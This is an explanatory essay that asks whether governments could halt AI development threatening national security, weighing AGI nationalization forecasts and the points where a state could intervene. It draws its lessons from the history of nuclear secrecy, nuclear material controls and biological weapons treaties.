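# Whether governments and militaries can halt AI development that threatens national security

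## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a dual-use technology, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. A system that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for an attacker. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, called frontier models. They do so with minimal oversight, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The US government, by contrast, ran the development of nuclear weapons from the outset and has never authorized a private company to build a nuclear weapon, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts.

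Many people expect that if an AI system threatened national security, the government, and above all the military, would step in and stop it. Anyone who believes this has less reason to worry about what AI companies are building. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, lists the belief that government regulation will intervene and prevent problems. It also lists the belief that nobody can control research or ban AI, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

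Stopping a technology, in the sense that matters for this prediction, means getting everyone to quit developing it, including domestic companies, the government itself and foreign rivals. Most people who make the prediction mean something weaker.

### Who holds the claim, and why

The simplest version of the claim is that the military already has better AI than the companies and keeps it secret. This belief is more common outside the AI industry than in it, and it has some historical basis, since for decades after the Second World War the US armed forces and intelligence agencies got much of the best electronics and cryptography first. American agencies also used generative AI early, though in the case Fortune (2024) reported, a Silicon Valley contractor supplied it. That case was Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking in which AI wrote evidence summaries for possible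 criminal cases, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The operation found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had found alone, and 400% more people.

The US military still gets advanced technology from private firms. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how technology firms remade US defence contracting after the Pentagon had lost its lead in innovation. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, was one of the few language models cleared for the Defense Department's classified networks until a dispute in early 2026. The department would have had little reason to depend on a vendor if it secretly had a better model. Secret models for narrow jobs such as codebreaking may well exist. A secret frontier model would only make the military one more developer, and it is much less likely to exist because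 it would need enormous data centres and a large share of a small pool of researchers, both of which are hard to hide.

A more considered version of the claim puts the takeover in the future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of it in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that, whether or not anyone liked it, the US government would be running "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all cognitive work.) His main arguments were that start-ups cannot keep Chinese spies from copying their models, and that no country will leave a decisive weapon under the sole command of a chief executive. He also doubted that companies racing one another would slow down when safety required it.

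Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late, as it did with the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks the government's role might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud providers and AI companies, and he doesn't expect soldiers to enter the laboratories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

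When Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled in early 2026 over what the military might do with Claude, several commentators treated the dispute as a question of sovereignty. Alex Karp, who heads the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry which took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused the military would bring about its own nationalization, Fortune (2026) reported. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by John Gruber (2026), wrote that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and sought to dictate terms to the US military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Noah Smith made the general case in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argued that a state that loses its monopoly on force can no longer make laws or defend anyone, so it lets citizens own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs.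 Once frontier AI looks like a weapon of mass destruction, he concluded, every state will try to seize control of it. This is a good argument that states will try to control frontier AI, but it gives them no reason to go without it.

Others also expect government control but think it will come gradually rather than in a single seizure. They call this soft nationalization, in which the government adds one power after another while the companies stay privately owned. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 article in the Cairo Review, describes the likely sequence in the United States. The government first demands visibility through reports and model evaluations. It then makes permission conditional, giving officials a say over certain training runs and releases. After that, it integrates the companies into its operations, so that they do classified work and give the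 state priority in a crisis. The government would seriously consider outright seizure only if it found these measures inadequate or a crisis struck, because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that could not be settled quickly. Some who expect soft nationalization add that Washington will not slow AI down unilaterally while China continues, because it wants the controls in order to stay ahead.

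The boldest version of the claim is that the state will stop whatever threatens it. Aschenbrenner came close to saying this in a 2024 podcast quoted in Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026). Asked what would happen if the head of Microsoft had his engineers break into the President's computer, he answered, "They'd be shut down." The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz tells a similar story in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, an interview recorded in February 2026. He says he told a White House official in the previous administration that regulating AI models amounts to outlawing mathematics, and the official replied that the government could do that, having done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s. This is only Horowitz's recollection of a private meeting, and he thinks the precedent supports the opposite conclusion, since the Soviet Union got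 the bomb anyway, down to the trigger mechanism.

Anton Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, gives the most careful recent argument that government "simply will not tolerate" powerful AI spreading freely. He argues that modern states are far stronger than those that failed to contain the printing press, and that AI depends on big data centres, nervous investors and official goodwill, all of which give a state leverage over it. Leicht even thinks the lockdown could be stable, because whoever controls the best AI can use it to watch everyone else's chips and software. But in his view, stability partly depends on the leading project continuing to "accelerate ahead to widen the gap". He therefore foresees a state that decides who may have AI while its development speeds up.

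People who hold the bolder versions of the claim often add that the government needs no new law. Leicht suggests reading the two main sets of US export rules, one for arms and one for dual-use goods, along with the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence, and working out how quickly a President could turn an AI company into an arm of the state. The suggestion has some basis in practice, since President Biden's 2023 order on AI used that act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, as the Cairo Review article notes. But requiring a company to report is a much weaker measure than ordering it to stop. Congress wrote the export laws to keep goods and knowledge from foreigners, and the Defense Production Act to get things made. Using either to forbid a company to train a model in the United States would be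 novel, and the courts might not accept it unless judges already believed in the danger.

### Four things called control

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can mean four different things. A state can own a technology, as it owns its warheads. It can direct the use of a technology that someone else owns, as when it tells a contractor what to build. It can restrict who gets the technology, for instance through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Or it can halt the technology's development.

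A government can take control of AI development without halting it, as a scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) shows. The US government centralizes all domestic frontier AI development, decides what the project works on, and tries to keep every other country from advancing. It then accelerates the work, aiming to build systems far smarter than human experts, which alarms other states. According to the paper, such a project could still make a later halt easier. Domestic work would be simpler to stop with fewer separate developers to coordinate, and if those running the project came to think its course too dangerous, they could turn to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. The government would still have to decide to stop, and Aschenbrenner's description of the job his project leader would face, "to build AGI, and to build it fast", suggests that the pressure would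 be to keep going.

### Making a frontier model, and where a state could step in

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which may number hundreds of billions or more. The weights start out random. During a training run, which uses a data centre full of specialised chips, the model predicts what comes next in stretches of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. After an enormous number of these steps, the developer trains the model further by rewarding it for following instructions or completing tasks such as repairing a program. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they find out what a model can do by testing it during the run or afterwards.

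The amount of calculation, or compute, is what makes this expensive. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a common rule of thumb for the main part of a run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Take a model with 100 billion weights (10¹¹) and 10 trillion tokens (10¹³). Training it needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips will be busy for about 17 days. The largest runs are well beyond this.

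Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. Producing one token takes roughly 2 × N operations, here 2 × 10¹¹, so the training run took as many operations as generating thirty trillion tokens. At two bytes per weight, the whole model fits in a 200-gigabyte file, which a portable drive can hold. Anyone with that file and a modest amount of hardware can run the model without repeating any of the work that produced it.

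A state could intervene at several points in AI development. Advanced chips are scarce and nobody can build the technology without them, so a government can limit their sale or export before training starts. If it knows a training run is under way, it can order the developer to stop or cut power to the data centre. Once the model's weights exist, it can guard, seize or destroy them, but this works only if there are no other copies. These measures come too late if the developer has already published the weights for anyone to download, as some companies do with open-weight models.

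The last point is deployment, when the developer makes the trained model available to users. The company's own staff often start using the model weeks or months before the public hears of it. Outside customers normally send their requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights, so the developer can cut them off at once. The US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline acted at this point. Such an order does not by itself remove the weights or affect the next training run.

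### What counts as a threat

"Threatens national security" covers at least three dangers. An enemy, a terrorist or a lone attacker might misuse a model, for example to break into a power grid or design a pathogen. A rival state might get better AI first. People might also lose control of the AI itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines whether the US government could detect and respond to such threats, uses loss of control as its first scenario. In that scenario, AI systems speed up AI research, the improved systems speed it up further, and the danger may arrive quickly.

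A state has reason to respond differently to misuse, a rival's lead and the loss of human control. The natural remedy for misuse is to keep the model from people who would misuse it while friendly users keep their access. A rival's lead is a reason to build faster. Only the loss of human control gives a government a direct reason to stop AI development on its own side, and officials have the least experience with that danger.

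Dangerous AI capabilities can also be useful to governments. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers alarms the officials who protect a country's networks and attracts those who attack other countries' networks. In the United States, the National Security Agency does both jobs. According to press reports cited in the Cairo Review article, by June 2026 the agency was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, while Anthropic was withholding the model from general release because it considered it too dangerous.

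### What a halt would take

A halt, as defined here, has five requirements. The state has to notice that someone is developing something dangerous (detection). It has to prefer stopping the work to owning the technology (will). It needs a legal or physical way to stop the work at home (means) and some way to get the same result abroad (reach). Finally, the halt has to last (duration).

All of these conditions are necessary. A government that fails to detect a training run learns of the danger only after the weights exist, and the capability may have surprised the developer too. If the government lacks the will to stop the work, good detection makes matters worse, because a government that discovers a powerful capability and wants it will fund it. A government with the will but not the means ends up making speeches or issuing an order that a court suspends. If it can't stop work abroad, development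 continues there, and the fear of falling behind weakens its will to stop work at home. The halt must also last, since stopping for eighteen months only delays the capability. As chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, a given capability requires less hardware, so a government that wants to prevent it has to monitor more and smaller data centres.

A halt requires all five conditions to hold, so its probability is the chance of detection, times the chance of will given detection, and so on. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the probability of a halt is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one step falls to 5% and the other four stay at 80%, it is about 2%. These invented figures only illustrate that high chances on four conditions cannot make up for a low chance on the fifth. The usual argument for the claim, that the US government is immensely powerful,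 mostly concerns just one of the conditions, means.

The best reply is that an AI disaster could meet several of the conditions at once by creating political will, loosening legal limits and bringing rival governments into negotiations. Aschenbrenner cites the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national output. But no government wanted to keep the virus for itself, as one might with advanced AI, and Aschenbrenner uses the comparison to predict a crash programme to build superintelligence rather than to halt it.

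## Nuclear secrets and nuclear material

Nuclear weapons offer the strongest support for the claim that governments stop technologies that threaten them. The US government owned the technology from the start, and the danger was clear after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large industrial plants can make. Governments have tried to control both this material and the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and they have been far more successful with the material.

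### Keeping the secret

Physicists kept nuclear secrets before any government required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré in the United States, led colleagues in withholding results that might help Germany. The most important was probably a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Arvin Quist's history of classification, which suggests that the German effort might have gone quite differently without this secrecy. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign, judged its success limited or ambiguous at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

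Congress made the secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The bill began as a liberal measure that most scientists supported. While Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and legislators learned that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. Congress then toughened the section on "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information". The Act put nuclear weapons work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the commission a monopoly on the material for bombs.

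The Act also created Restricted Data, a category covering information on how to make or use atomic weapons and how to produce the material for them. Most classified information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a university physicist with no government contract, and stays secret until the government releases it. A 1954 revision added weapon design to the definition and let private industry into nuclear power. Prosecutions under the rule are very rare. As Mark and Scher explain, a trial can force the government to reveal more of the secret it is trying to protect.

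The Act came too late to protect the most important secret, the design of the plutonium bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, separately passed on similar information. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the weapon on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date, and the US government learned of the test only when an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Even with the design, Soviet scientists needed four years, largely because they had to find uranium, build a reactor and make plutonium.

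The Act also cut off Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, from American nuclear secrets. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952.

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs US nuclear weapons, set out to test whether a small country could design a bomb without any secret information. It named the effort the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown "Nth" country that analysts feared would acquire nuclear weapons next. The laboratory assigned the project to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

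National Security Archive (2025), a collection of newly declassified records on the project, describes the rules. The physicists could use only published literature and unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. After about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium bomb that was too big for a missile but would fit in a lorry or an aircraft. Dobson and Selden learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that it would have exploded with a force on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

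The work required able physicists. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, said the three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not, and they had twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors to read. Above all, they didn't build anything. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, points out that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling the device without getting killed. The US government still thinks the knowledge is worth guarding. When the Department of Energy released the reports, it blacked out even the list of public sources the physicists had read.

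The born-secret rule came into conflict with the First Amendment in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article about the hydrogen bomb for The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, and said that everything in it came from unclassified sources. The government argued that it still contained Restricted Data. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order barring the magazine from disclosing that data "in any manner" (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in MTSU's encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

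The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn about published sources that revealed the same secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several more threatened to. Because the secret was now public, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran Morland's article in November.

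Informal pressure had worked better in 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission had to persuade only one magazine. Scientific American agreed to change an article by the physicist Hans Bethe and burn the 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 the government had a statute written to protect nuclear secrets and a judge who accepted its account of the danger, but it still lost within months because too many people could work out the secret. The law also remains unsettled, since Mark and Scher note that Warren's decision doesn't bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule.

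### Controlling the material

A choke point is a scarce input required to make a technology. For nuclear weapons, it is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the plants that produced these materials and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Uranium from the ground is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind needed for bombs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave alike chemically and differ in mass by only about 1%, so a plant has to separate them in many tiny steps, nowadays by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it. A heavily shielded chemical plant then has to extract it from the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive. The Livermore study estimated that a reactor and processing plants for a small arsenal would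 cost $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money. According to the National Security Archive, running them would have cost another $10 million a year and required several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium. Such plants are also slow to build and hard to hide.

The international system for monitoring this material rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament, so the five remain free to develop better weapons.

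The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their commitment not to acquire them. These checks, known as safeguards, are based on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of a nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

| Material | One significant quantity | How soon inspectors aim to detect its loss |
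|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month; three months if it is still in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month; three months if it is still in used fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some weapons experts think these amounts too generous, since a skilled bomb-maker might need less.

Each state reports its nuclear material to the agency and keeps accounts for every plant. Inspectors visit, measure samples and compare the results with the books. For any period they work out

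material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material would be zero. Real measurements have errors, and in a big plant these can be large. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and cameras in the halls to help detect secret movements of material that the accounts could miss.

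This works well for material a state has declared, but finding secret plants is much harder. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large weapons programme, partly at sites the agency had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. Many states have signed it, but it is voluntary. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's hidden programme in 2002.

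The agency can't stop anyone either. It reports violations to its 35-country board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear states has a veto. The council imposed sanctions on Iran, which in 2015 accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, then complied less as American sanctions tightened. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A state can also leave the NPT on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

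### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world of the 1970s might have 15, 20 or even 25 nuclear powers, which he considered the "greatest possible danger and hazard", according to the National Security Archive. Four countries had tested a bomb when he spoke. Today nine have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal.

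Two of the newcomers used civilian technology to get past the choke point on nuclear material. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm connected to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs and supplier lists home to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant and tested weapons in 1998.

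Khan then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. The network also gave Libya documents on how to make a weapon. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from a factory in Malaysia, and Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. American and British intelligence had been following the network for some time, but it had traded for well over a decade before anyone shut it down. By then Iran had its first centrifuge designs, and closing the network could not undo that.

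South Africa enriched its own uranium and built six nuclear bombs during the 1970s and 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled around 1990, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. De Klerk disclosed the bombs publicly in 1993. IAEA inspectors checked the production records and found no sign that the country had kept any back. No other state has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. South Africa disarmed after it had stopped needing the weapons, as the war in neighbouring Angola was ending and the Soviet threat was fading. The government also wanted to end its isolation, and critics suspect that it didn't want a Black majority government to inherit the bombs.

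### Whether governments wanted to stop

Some expect an AI disaster to create the political will for a halt. Hiroshima is the closest thing to a historical test of that idea. In a study that Hatz reviews, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe write that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have looked naive. The most ambitious came from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal in March 1946. The committee wanted an international body to own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity, so that no country could secretly make bombs under cover of a power programme.

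Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and barred Security Council members from vetoing them. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone set up controls. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. Hatz reports two complementary explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Persuasion may not have worked in any case, since Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945.

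Even the shock of the atomic bomb led to only about a year of serious negotiation over controlling it. Throughout the talks, the United States kept making bombs and the Soviet Union kept working to build its own. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946.

Truman faced a simpler version of the question after the Soviet test of 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, whether to begin a crash programme on a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon gets much of its energy from nuclear fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. At the end of October, all eight members present advised against the programme. Six wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to renounce it too. The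 committee also objected that nobody had a workable design and that the leading idea needed large amounts of tritium, which reactors could make only by producing less plutonium for ordinary bombs.

Its members considered the danger that the Soviet Union would build the weapon anyway, but argued that American work on it wouldn't deter the Soviets from trying and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, arguing that the country could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly. Truman discussed the matter with three advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By the participants' accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice. American scientists found a workable design in 1951 and tested it in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb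 that used some fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

Truman's government was about as well placed as any could be to stop a technology at home. He knew what his scientists were proposing, and the state owned the laboratories and the material. He went ahead with the hydrogen bomb because he believed he couldn't stop the Soviet programme, and he may well have been right. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the 1940s, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But the United States never tried the advisers' proposal to ask other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon, so nobody knows how Moscow would have responded.

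### What the count of nuclear states proves

The optimistic reading is that control worked. Kennedy's forecast was too high by half or more, and governments have kept a technology from the 1940s out of most of the world for eighty years. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. No terrorist group is widely reported to have obtained one, which Mark and Scher count as a possible, if indirect, success for the secrecy rules.

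Controls on material probably deserve more of that credit than secrecy does, given what happened at Livermore and in the Progressive case. But scarcity of material can't explain why rich countries have held back. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, over a thousand significant quantities, and has no bomb. Like Germany and South Korea, it relies on American protection, and it has signed the NPT. Countries like these have stayed non-nuclear mostly because they preferred to, under some pressure from Washington, and their preferences could change. Controls on material matter most for states and groups that want a bomb. Even then, the controls have delayed them more often than stopped them, and Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs despite the controls.

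The pessimistic reading is based on the countries that developed nuclear weapons. American scientists started work because they feared a German bomb, and most continued after Germany was out of the race. The Soviet Union built its bomb because the United States had one, and China, India and Pakistan later built theirs for much the same reason. The world had around 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s and still has about 12,000. Both readings are accurate, but the optimistic one describes success in restricting who gets nuclear weapons. The pessimistic one is more relevant to halting development, because no country in a nuclear race stopped developing the weapons while its rival continued.

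### The nuclear analogy for AI

People who write about AI policy often draw on this history. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for advanced AI similar to the IAEA, and others have called for a Manhattan Project or a Baruch Plan for AI. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful despite the large differences between the technologies, because writers mostly borrow nuclear vocabulary, such as deterrence, learn from past failures, and cite 1946 to show that serious people once considered radical forms of control, rather than treat the history as a template. This is a reason to study nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect governments to control AI as well as they have controlled plutonium.

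The works reviewed suggest that governments will, in several respects, do worse at controlling AI than they did with nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands, and there has been no equivalent of Hiroshima to make governments agree on the danger. Toby Ord, drawing on the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project, argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Researchers looking for a choke point usually treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium. Girish Sastry and colleagues develop this comparison but acknowledge its limits: chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and a trained model can leak as a file, which has no real nuclear parallel. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs a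 reactor or an enrichment plant.

Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" doubt that anyone could copy the agency directly, since it has had trouble enforcing rules about even nuclear material. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods well in advance. Wasil and colleagues also regard verification as the foundation of any agreement, and they expect states to open up only as far as they consider the danger serious. Boudreaux and colleagues see a political obstacle before the technical one. They say the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and agreed that they didn't want more nuclear states, and that the United States and China would need a comparable understanding about AI.

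Mark and Scher go furthest in proposing to reuse nuclear law. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, even when it takes place outside government. No agency has the authority to do this now, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Enforcement would be harder than with nuclear research because people can share AI work, and even start developing AI, from a personal computer. The government would also have to defend any ban on publication in court by showing that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 the Justice Department could cite the effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, thought the government had no comparable evidence for AI and that a court might reject the danger as speculative.

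## Biological weapons and pathogen research

Making material for a nuclear bomb takes an industrial plant that satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit, but making biological weapons doesn't require such a conspicuous facility. A laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample, vaccine makers use much of the same equipment, and doctors have to study the same organisms to treat the diseases they cause. In these respects, pathogens resemble AI models more than uranium does.

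### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stock and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. The Army had been developing the weapons since the Second World War. Some in the Pentagon argued that toxins, the poisons some organisms make, were chemical weapons, so the United States could keep them. Nixon renounced those too in February 1970, and by 1973 the Army had destroyed its stocks.

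President Nixon's shutdown of the US biological weapons program is about as close as any government has come to halting its own development of a working weapon. Even then, compliance was not quite complete. In 1975 a Senate committee found that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of the President's order.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to keep some offensive capability, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favoured giving it up, and few commanders had plans that depended on it. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and a change of wind can carry them the wrong way. The armed forces also kept their nuclear and chemical weapons, though Nixon promised not to use the chemical weapons first. He reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

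The American military gave up biological weapons even though secret field trials had demonstrated that they could kill on a huge scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. The review doubts that fear of a global plague explains the decision, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. It also doubts Regis's suggestion that Nixon was reacting to a 1968 accident at a test site in Utah that killed 3,000 sheep, because the cause was nerve gas. The review finds it more plausible that defence planners worried about hostile poor countries acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it stood to lose if other countries learned from its research how to make a cheap substitute.

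On this account, the military could accept the halt because it had other ways to do the same job and because the technology helped weaker rivals most. Neither reason applied when Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Advanced AI looks more like the hydrogen bomb, since the Pentagon wants it and has no substitute for it.

### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and 187 states had joined by 2024. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention defines the banned items largely by purpose and allows pathogens in types and quantities that peaceful work can justify, so an inspector who found a tank of anthrax bacteria would still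 have to determine its intended use.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues report that it has a support unit with three full-time staff, whereas nuclear safeguards are run by an agency. Since 1987, members have been supposed to submit yearly reports on their laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but nobody has the power to check these reports on site.

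The Soviet Union signed the convention and became one of its three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. At about the same time, it was setting up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed biological weapons from 1973 to 1991. Wasil and colleagues put its workforce at more than 50,000. Biopreparat produced large quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some of its agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. The treaty may have made the programme more attractive, since the Soviet Union could now expect to be the only superpower with such weapons. But Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

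Western governments had one strong clue that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. American officials soon suspected an accident at a weapons plant. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed families, mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

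Outsiders argued for 13 years about an accident in a city of more than a million people. They learned how big the Soviet effort was only when people who had run it defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, reached Britain in 1989, when Biopreparat had been running for about 16 years. Alibek went to the United States in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons programme did not stop as soon as the American and British governments discovered it. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and Boris Yeltsin banned offensive work in 1992. Mutual visits to laboratories began but lapsed in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military sites to inspection. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive programme.

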